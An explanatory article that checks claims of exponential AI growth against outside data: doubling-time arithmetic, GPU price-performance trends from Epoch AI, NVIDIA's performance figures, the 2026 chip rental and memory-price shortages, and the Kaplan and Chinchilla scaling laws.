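# Exponential growth in AI capability and computing hardware, and why doubling rates mislead intuition

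## What the claim says and how doubling times work

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period of time. Money at fixed interest grows this way, and so does a colony of bacteria with plenty to eat. Such a quantity has a fixed doubling time, so it takes just as long to double when it is large as when it is small. People in the AI industry often describe their field this way. The popular claim is that language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the chips they run on double in power several times every two years, while costs fall sharply. If that is right, their power will grow much more in the next few years than most people would guess, since most people in experiments guess too low when they extend an exponential series by eye.

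### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the million tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine its predictions, and a large model has billions of them.

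Training sets those numbers. Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, compares it to a guessing game of a trillion rounds in which the model predicts the next word, checks the answer and adjusts. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time a user types something, so the two costs can change independently.

Both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and AI chips perform many of these operations at once. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA is their leading supplier. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarized by the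 legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### The claim in its proponents' words

Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, states the claim in unusually definite terms in a short post, *Three Observations*. His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computation and data. His second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. For comparison, he cites Moore's law for computer chips as a doubling every 18 months. His third, which he does not quantify, is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

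Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the company's annual conference in March 2026 that one generation of its systems had increased the number of tokens produced per watt by a factor of 35, where Moore's law would have given perhaps 1.5. "Nobody would have expected 35 times higher," he said, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote. Altman and Huang both run companies that gain when investors and customers believe such figures, so the figures need checking against outside measurements.

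Together, the two men make claims about three quantities. Ability is what a model can do. Hardware is how much computing a chip delivers, and the figure depends heavily on whether one measures it per chip, per watt or per dollar. Cost is what a user pays for a fixed level of ability. Each can grow or fall at its own rate, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Altman's claim about ability is much weaker than the popular one. A logarithm rises by a fixed amount each time its input doubles. If resources double every year, intelligence in Altman's sense rises by the same amount every year, so resources grow exponentially while intelligence grows linearly. At constant prices, a developer who achieved a certain gain by raising spending from \$10 million to \$100 million would have to spend \$1 billion to achieve the same gain again, and \$10 billion to achieve it a third time.

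It is also unclear what doubling an ability would mean. Doubling is well defined for dollars and hours because they have a true zero. Intelligence has no agreed zero, so calling one model twice as intelligent as another is like calling a 20°C day twice as hot as a 10°C day. Test scores mostly have the same problem, but some measures of ability avoid it, such as the length of task a model can complete, which researchers measure in hours of human work.

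### From doubling time to yearly growth

A quantity that starts at N<sub>0</sub> and has a doubling time T reaches, after a time t,

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

If a quantity doubles every T months, its yearly growth factor is g = 2<sup>12/T</sup>, and it grows by 100 × (g − 1) percent per year. Conversely, a yearly factor of g gives a doubling time of T = 12 × log 2 / log g months. The halving time of a falling price is calculated the same way, so Altman's tenfold fall per year means a halving every 3.6 months.

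In his own example, prices fall much faster than his rule of tenfold a year. He says the price per token dropped about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over roughly fifteen months, that is a 55-fold drop per year, whereas his rule would have given a total drop of about 18-fold in that time. The two models also differ in capability, so the example only loosely compares prices at a fixed level of capability.

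The table converts the rates that come up most often.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in two years | Growth over two years | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 times (41%) | 1 | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times (59%) | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 2 times (100%) | 2 | 4 times | 32 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times (183%) | 3 | 8 times | 181 times |
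| 7 months | 3.3 times (228%) | 3.4 | 11 times | 380 times |
| 6 months | 4 times (300%) | 4 | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 months | 8 times (700%) | 6 | 64 times | 32,768 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times (900%) | 6.6 | 100 times | 100,000 times |

If "several" means at least three, then several doublings in two years require a doubling time of eight months or less. Moore's law never came near that. (The banker's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth is no help at these speeds. It works well at 5% interest, but at 300% a year it gives a doubling time of 2.8 months when the true one is six.)

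### The last doubling, and the log scale

Doubling 1 repeatedly gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling adds as much as the starting amount and all the earlier growth combined, so the step from 16 to 32 adds 16. A quantity that doubles every four months for five years grows to 32,768 times its starting size, and half of that final amount is added in the last four months. Halfway through the five years, it is 181 times its starting size, which is only about half of one percent of its final size.

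This is why an exponential curve on ordinary graph paper looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot straight up. Every stretch of the curve has the same shape, and the point where it appears to turn upward moves when the chart is redrawn with a taller axis. As Altman wrote in a later post, in June 2025, the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

For this reason researchers usually plot such data on a log scale, an axis on which equal distances are equal multiplications, so that the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms on both sides of the growth formula gives

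$$\log N = \log N_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T} \cdot t$$

which is a straight line in t, and its slope depends only on the doubling time. Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight on such a chart. Slowing growth bends downward, and super-exponential growth, where the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, bends upward. The convenience comes at some cost in honesty. On an axis that covers six powers of ten, an error of a factor of two shifts a point by only 5% of the chart's height, so data can seem to hug a line that they miss by half.

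A small error in the estimated doubling time becomes a large error in a long-range forecast. Suppose one quantity doubles every four months and another every seven. After six months, they are 2.8 and 1.8 times their starting size, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. After five years, the first has doubled 15 times and is 32,768 times its starting size. The second has doubled about 8.6 times and is about 380 times its starting size, smaller by a factor of 86.

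### Combining two rates

Many of the quantities in this debate are products of others. The computing power that a company can buy, for instance, is its budget multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. When two growing quantities multiply, the exponents add:

$$2^{t/T_1} \cdot 2^{t/T_2} = 2^{\,t\,(1/T_1 + 1/T_2)}$$

The growth rates therefore add, and so do the reciprocals of the doubling times: 1/T = 1/T<sub>1</sub> + 1/T<sub>2</sub>. Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every 24 months and the budget doubles every 12. Since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, the amount of computing bought doubles every eight months. That meets the test of three doublings in two years, although neither factor does alone, and two of the three doublings come from the larger budget. For a ratio, the reciprocals subtract. If chips double in speed every 12 months while their price doubles every 24, speed per dollar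 doubles only every 24 months.

The rule also prevents counting the same gain twice. Cheaper computing is one reason the price of a given level of AI falls, so multiplying Altman's tenfold yearly price fall by a separate figure for better chips counts the improvement in chips twice.

### S-curves

No physical quantity doubles for ever. Bacteria run out of food, and a chip industry could run out of electricity or customers. The usual picture of growth that meets a limit is the S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential, passes an inflection point where growth is steepest, and levels off below a ceiling. The standard formula, the logistic function, is

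$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t<sub>0</sub> the time of the inflection point. Long before t<sub>0</sub> the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, and the formula reduces to K·e<sup>r(t − t<sub>0</sub>)</sup>. That is plain exponential growth.

An S-curve departs late from the exponential it started on. It is only 10% below the exponential when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, K, and 50% below at the inflection point, where the quantity reaches half of K. If the measurements scatter by a factor of two, which is common in this field, an analyst can hardly see the bend before the inflection point, and by then less than one doubling is left. So a straight line on a log chart does not rule out an S-curve. Knowing that growth will end some day also doesn't help much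 in predicting when, because K can hardly be estimated from the early data.

### How many doublings, of what, measured how

The popular claim covers two years, so it makes sense to convert every growth figure to a number of doublings in two years, and to ask what doubled and how it was measured. NVIDIA's own figures show how much these details matter.

NVIDIA's own figures for growth range from two doublings in two years to more than eight, though they measure different things. *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that the performance of a single GPU rose 1,000 times in a decade, or two doublings every two years. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO* reports that Huang, in a conversation with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, put progress in chips and software together at "somewhere near 100,000x" a decade, or 3.3 doublings every two years. He also called this "Moore's law squared", but squaring his own figure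 for Moore's law, 100 times a decade, gives only 10,000 times. A film in the 2026 keynote gives a figure of "40 million times more compute in just ten years", or about five doublings every two years. In the same keynote, Huang said that a one-gigawatt data centre's rate of producing tokens would rise from 2 million to 700 million within two years, a figure he said was calculated. That is an increase of 350 times, or about 8.5 doublings.

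The figure of 40 million is the easiest to break down. According to NVIDIA, its first computer for AI, in 2016, had eight GPUs and ran at 170 trillion FLOP/s, and a rack of its newest system, Vera Rubin, runs at 3.6 million trillion, about 21,000 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 1,900 must come from counting a much larger installation or from something other than raw speed; the film does not explain it. The new rack also holds 72 GPUs, nine times as many, so the gain per GPU is roughly 2,400. Even that somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer chips reach their top speed on shorter and less precise numbers.

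Moore's law, the baseline for all these comparisons, is also stated inconsistently. Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction concerned the number of transistors on a chip, and TechSpot gives its pace as a doubling every year. Altman uses 18 months, and NVIDIA's page on Huang's law uses two years. Over a decade, these rates give 1,024-fold, about 100-fold and 32-fold growth. Smaller transistors now explain little of the progress. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, attributed only a factor of 2.5 in the 1,000-fold gain per GPU to them, or about 1.3 of the ten doublings.

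None of these hardware figures is adjusted for chip prices. A GPU that is twice as fast but costs twice as much provides no more computing per dollar.

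## How much computing a dollar of AI chips buys

A company that buys AI chips cares about price-performance, the computing speed it gets per dollar of the purchase price. The two "laws" people quote most often in this debate describe other quantities.

### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law counts transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip's circuits. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, expected the number on a chip to keep doubling every year for another ten years, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. For several decades smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so people began using the law as shorthand for speed and price too. That link has weakened since the early 2010s, and the newest manufacturing processes often don't bring the usual cost savings, according to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*.

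Huang's law goes back to a 2018 speech in which Jensen Huang said, "There's a new law going on" (quoted in The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*). He said that NVIDIA's GPUs had made molecular dynamics simulations 25 times faster in five years, where Moore's law would have made them ten times faster. His figure amounts to a doubling every 13 months. In 2023 NVIDIA applied the name to its thousandfold gain per GPU in a decade, which is a gain in a number on a specification sheet rather than in the speed of one kind of scientific program.

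### Price-performance from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated how fast GPU speed per dollar had grown. Earlier estimates ranged from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 4.4, and one of them used only nine data points. Epoch merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each chip's speed by its price. It found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is about 33% growth a year, or 0.8 doublings in two years. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years, so GPU prices rose much more slowly than speed.

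Among the 26 listed GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch suspected that this was faster than for the full list partly because laboratories moved to better models among those already available. Price-performance grew more slowly among the GPUs that offered the best value each month, doubling every 2.95 years. Epoch concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years best described the whole period, and that Huang's law strongly overstated the growth in price-performance.

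The study measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 32 binary digits. This is a bigger weakness now than it was then, though AI developers had already begun moving to shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips, found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying blocks of numbers) made chips about ten times faster. A series limited to 32-bit arithmetic misses that gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a widely used chart of this kind, warns that real performance may be higher for this reason.

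### Chips sold from 2023 to 2025

Epoch's newer 2026 analysis multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Both come to 16,000 trillion "bit-operations" a second, so the H100's faster work on shorter numbers doesn't raise its total. At \$26,000, Epoch's figure for the H100's price in 2025, a dollar bought about 600 billion bit-operations per second.

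The other change is that Epoch AI looked at what customers actually bought. For each quarter it calculated

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \, b_i \, n_i}{\sum_i p_i \, n_i}$$

where, for each type of chip i, s is the peak speed, b the bit width, n the number sold in the quarter and p the price. The top line is all the computing power sold and the bottom line all the money spent on it. The result equals an average of the chips' individual price-performance in which each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. A superb chip that hardly anyone buys therefore makes little difference.

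Across 24 types of chip, the average dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means a doubling every 1.7 years. Two years therefore bring about 1.2 doublings, or 1.5 at the top of the interval.

The growth was very uneven. The averages and shares below are calculated from Epoch's quarterly data, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1.

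| Quarter | Spending on H100 and H200 | Spending on Blackwell chips (GB200, GB300) | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. The rate then rose to roughly a doubling per year as customers switched to NVIDIA's new Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025 most of them had switched, and average price-performance rose by only 2 or 3% from the previous quarter. The estimated trend therefore depends on the period chosen, ranging from near-stagnation for a series ending in mid-2024 to something close to Huang's law for one starting then.

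So the 49% rests on a single change of chip generation. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about how large the next generation's improvement will be or when it will arrive. A longer comparison in the same analysis somewhat supports the estimate. After inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast in bit-operations, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. That is a little over five doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

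As the same comparison shows, chips can become more expensive while computing becomes cheaper. Someone who needs the work of 200 P100s can buy one GB300 for the price of five or six P100s. But someone who needs only one P100's worth of computing gains nothing unless a cloud company rents out a small part of the newer chip.

Prices are the weakest part of the data. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch estimates prices from reported deals and executives' statements, and it uses a single price over time for every chip except the H100. The prices also aren't directly comparable across companies. NVIDIA's include its large profit margin, but for the chips Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centers, Epoch uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's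 Trainium2 more than four times as much. An outside customer would probably see much less of that advantage. These two chips don't explain the trend, because they made up only about 5% of spending in late 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average only from 2.3 to 2.2. But if in-house chips take a larger share of spending, the average will rise even if no chip improves.

A chip's price also depends on who may buy it. The H20, which NVIDIA slowed down to comply with American export rules and sold in China, delivered less than a third of the H100's bit-operations per dollar.

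### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

NVIDIA's own figures are larger mainly because the company leaves out price and counts an operation on short numbers as equal to one on long numbers. Its chief scientist, Dally, was open about this in his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), where he broke the thousandfold gain into its parts. He compared the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

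| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometres) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Making numbers a quarter as long gave a 16-fold gain because the work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about an eighteenth as much. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision surprisingly well. But designers can halve 8 bits only three times before reaching a single bit, and Blackwell chips have already made the first cut, to 4 bits. Shorter numbers also bring larger rounding errors. A value stored as an ordinary 4-bit integer can be off by up to 33%. Dally proposes a logarithmic format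 that would cut the worst error to 9%, which may make 4 bits practical for more models but won't produce another 16-fold gain.

There is less left to gain from specialised instructions. Before a chip calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. An older instruction then did one multiplication and one addition, which used 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the useful work. A newer one multiplies whole blocks of numbers, which uses about 160 picojoules, and the overhead has fallen to 16%. If NVIDIA eliminated all of that overhead, its chips would do only 1.16 times as much work with the same energy.

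Sparsity means skipping parameters whose value is zero. This doubles the H100's top speed, but only if a developer has prepared the model so that two of every four parameters are zero. Dally suggests making models sparser still, which could bring further gains, though removing more parameters risks losing something the model needs. Manufacturing can keep improving for some years, but it contributed only a small share of the gain.

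The gain from the K20X to the H100 shrinks from about 1,000-fold to about 127-fold, or from ten doublings to seven, when measured in Epoch's bit-operations and without sparsity. These figures don't adjust for the chips' prices.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these figures, including Epoch's, are for peak speed, which a chip reaches only when its arithmetic circuits are never idle. Dally also showed results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been two and a half years earlier. But in the meantime, better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximum figures come from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak speed. Nearly half of the doublings in this example came from software that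 owners of the old chip could also use.

The circuits often sit idle until data arrives from memory. An earlier version of NVIDIA's slides, hosted by the computing society ACM, lists the A100's memory bandwidth as 2 terabytes a second, and the H100's is 3.4. So the H100 can calculate 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but can read from memory only 1.7 times as fast. The gap has been widening for years. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips had doubled only every four years.

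Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters and uses all of them for every token. To produce one token for one user, an H100 has to read 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle almost the whole time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would generate the token no faster. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone. This greatly raises the output per chip, but storing every user's text takes memory, and each individual answer can be slower.

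Memory also dominates energy use. In Dally's table, which uses an older manufacturing process, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. Reading it from a small memory on the chip takes 5. Much of chip design now consists of keeping numbers close to the circuits that use them. Efficiency has improved more slowly than speed, and chips draw more power, with the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. Based on their specifications, peak operations per watt rose by a factor of only 1.8 from the A100 to the H100. Price-performance leaves out electricity and cooling, so when these make up a large share of the total cost of computing, that total falls somewhat more slowly than the price-performance trend suggests.

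### Rising rents in 2026

Epoch's series ends in 2025, and in 2026 the market moved the other way. Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips by the hour. If new chips deliver about 50% more computing per dollar each year, the rent for an old chip should fall by roughly a third a year, since nobody would pay more for the same computing on older hardware. Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips came into service.

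The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from \$1.70 an hour in October 2025 to \$2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Half of the suppliers that the firm asked for a few dozen H100s or H200s had none. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in this market. But it also surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about such contracts, which make up most of the business and rarely appear on public price lists. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports a similar rise using figures from another data firm, Silicon Data, from just under \$2 an hour for an H100 in January to close to \$3 by August. At those prices, a customer's dollar bought about a third less computing on the same chip in August than in January.

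Sources disagree on how much rents rose. An index by the firm Ornn put the newer B200 at \$2.31 an hour in early March and \$4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz, a venture investor. Silicon Data had the same chip at just under \$5 in January. In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published rent increases since the start of the year, based on Ornn's data, but two news reports give different figures for them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% and 54%. iXBT adds that H100 and B200 rents first fell by about 23% in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices were rising at that time.

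Advertised prices also cause confusion. In mid-October, H100s rented for \$2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was \$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large providers' list prices were rising too. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's rate for reserved blocks of H100s rose from \$5.19 to \$5.97 between August and October.

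Not all chips became more expensive to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by age and compares median prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from \$1.35 to \$1.60 an hour for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from \$1.77 to \$1.06 for older ones. For the newest group it rose from \$2.12 to \$5.45, partly because better and more expensive models entered the listings.

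Fewer purchase prices are available for 2026. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out GPUs, lists single H100 cards for sale at \$25,000 to \$35,000 in July. Epoch's figure for 2025 was \$26,000, so the H100, which first shipped in 2022, had apparently not become cheaper.

A shortage raises the price of computing without making newer chips less capable, and the increase disappears if supply catches up. While it lasts, a 50% increase in rents cancels about one year of technical progress for anyone who rents chips, at Epoch's rate of 49% a year.

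### The memory shortage

Demand for AI services drove much of the increase in rents, but expensive memory also contributed. Nearly all computers use DRAM as working memory, and AI chips use a fast, stacked version called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The same few manufacturers make both. When DRAM became expensive in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by far more than their own costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer chips to rent.

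Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reported estimates from the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, along with its forecast of another 90 to 95% rise in the first quarter of 2026. If the forecast was right, prices nearly tripled in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gave figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments were only about 4% higher, which implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high. On Epoch's trend, the amount of computing a dollar of AI chips buys takes almost four years to grow by the same factor.

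DRAM prices were still rising at the end of the year, but more slowly. *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that TrendForce estimates an increase of 10 to 15% for the fourth quarter, partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. For 2027, TrendForce expects smaller increases each quarter and perhaps none by the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The outlook for supply is less clear. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said leading manufacturers would cut supply by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce saw shipments continuing to grow.

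HBM matters more to AI chips than conventional DRAM does, but its price has been slower to rise because suppliers set it once a year. In January analysts expected HBM prices to rise by only 1 to 22% in 2026, depending on the manufacturer, compared with 54 to 116% for conventional DRAM, according to S&P Global (2026). TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM contracts for 2027 will cost several times as much. Memory prices may therefore raise the cost of AI chips much more in 2027 than in 2026. In August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory and storage chips would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These forecasts come from a firm that specialises in memory, but if they are roughly right, cloud companies will soon spend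 more on memory and storage chips than on everything else in their data centers.

The shortage has also begun to affect hardware designs. Manufacturers could meet only about 60% of NVIDIA's demand for the low-power DRAM in its Vera Rubin systems, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge*, and NVIDIA responded by putting less of it into each module. TrendForce also reports that NVIDIA is considering HBM with fewer layers or from an older generation for Rubin Ultra, a later chip, partly because DRAM may stay scarce through 2027. A chip with less or slower memory could produce fewer tokens per second even if its specified peak FLOP/s stayed the same.

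## Scaling laws: how a model's error falls as compute grows

Cheaper computing helps an AI developer only if more computing makes a better model. Scaling laws provide the best evidence that it does. These formulas relate a model's average error to its number of parameters, the amount of training text, and its training compute, which is the total number of operations in training.

The error that scaling laws describe is called the loss. At each position in a test text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. The model's loss is the average over a long text, measured in nats, and lower is better.

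To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes and plot their losses against parameters, data or compute, with log scales on both axes. If the points lie on a straight line, the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. (Exponential growth over time looks straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.)

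### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They found a power law for each of the three quantities, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. A model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, changed the loss by only a few percent. The law for compute held over eight powers of ten:

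$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Doubling the compute cuts it by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>). Using the other two exponents, the same reduction takes about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data.

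Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, he argues that Kaplan's graphs make scaling look better than it is. The loss appears to fall steadily, but each step to the right on the log scale takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Still, halving the loss from 4 nats to 2 is a big improvement, since it raises the probability a model typically gives to the right token from about 2% to 14%.

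### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again, which brings the total to six operations.

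Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. For every budget, the loss was lowest at a medium size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones saw too little text. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew about equally fast, each roughly with the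 square root of compute. The team also fitted a formula to all the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

By this reasoning, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the different split of compute between parameters and tokens may not explain the whole gain.

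Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why Kaplan's advice had been wrong. Developers normally adjust a model by smaller and smaller amounts as training goes on, and the model reaches its best loss only near the end of that schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models and read off losses partway through, which overstated the loss that short training runs could reach. Many of the team's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

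### The corrected constants

The Chinchilla team's fit also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
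| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original team confirmed the cause. It had averaged the fit's errors instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made the fitting program stop too early. The published margins of error were also far too narrow, since the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse.

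The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with the team's other experiments. The correction therefore supports the main advice, but it reduces the estimated room for improvement. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor E. With the original constants, the gap is 0.23. The standard error of E is 0.03, about a fifth of the corrected gap.

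When a developer splits compute well, both shrinking terms fall in proportion to C<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>, where the exponent is about −0.18 with the corrected constants. The table compares this with Kaplan's law. Its last row is far outside the range of any experiment.

| Increase in compute | Fall in total loss, by Kaplan's law | Fall in loss above the floor, by the corrected formula | Fall in total loss from Chinchilla's level, by the corrected formula |
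|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 11% | 34% | 2.7% |
| 100 times | 21% | 56% | 4.4% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 91% | 7.3% |

Ord's estimate that halving the error takes a million times the compute therefore depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. Under the later formula, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total loss, but about 50 times the compute would halve the part above the floor, which is the only part a developer can reduce.

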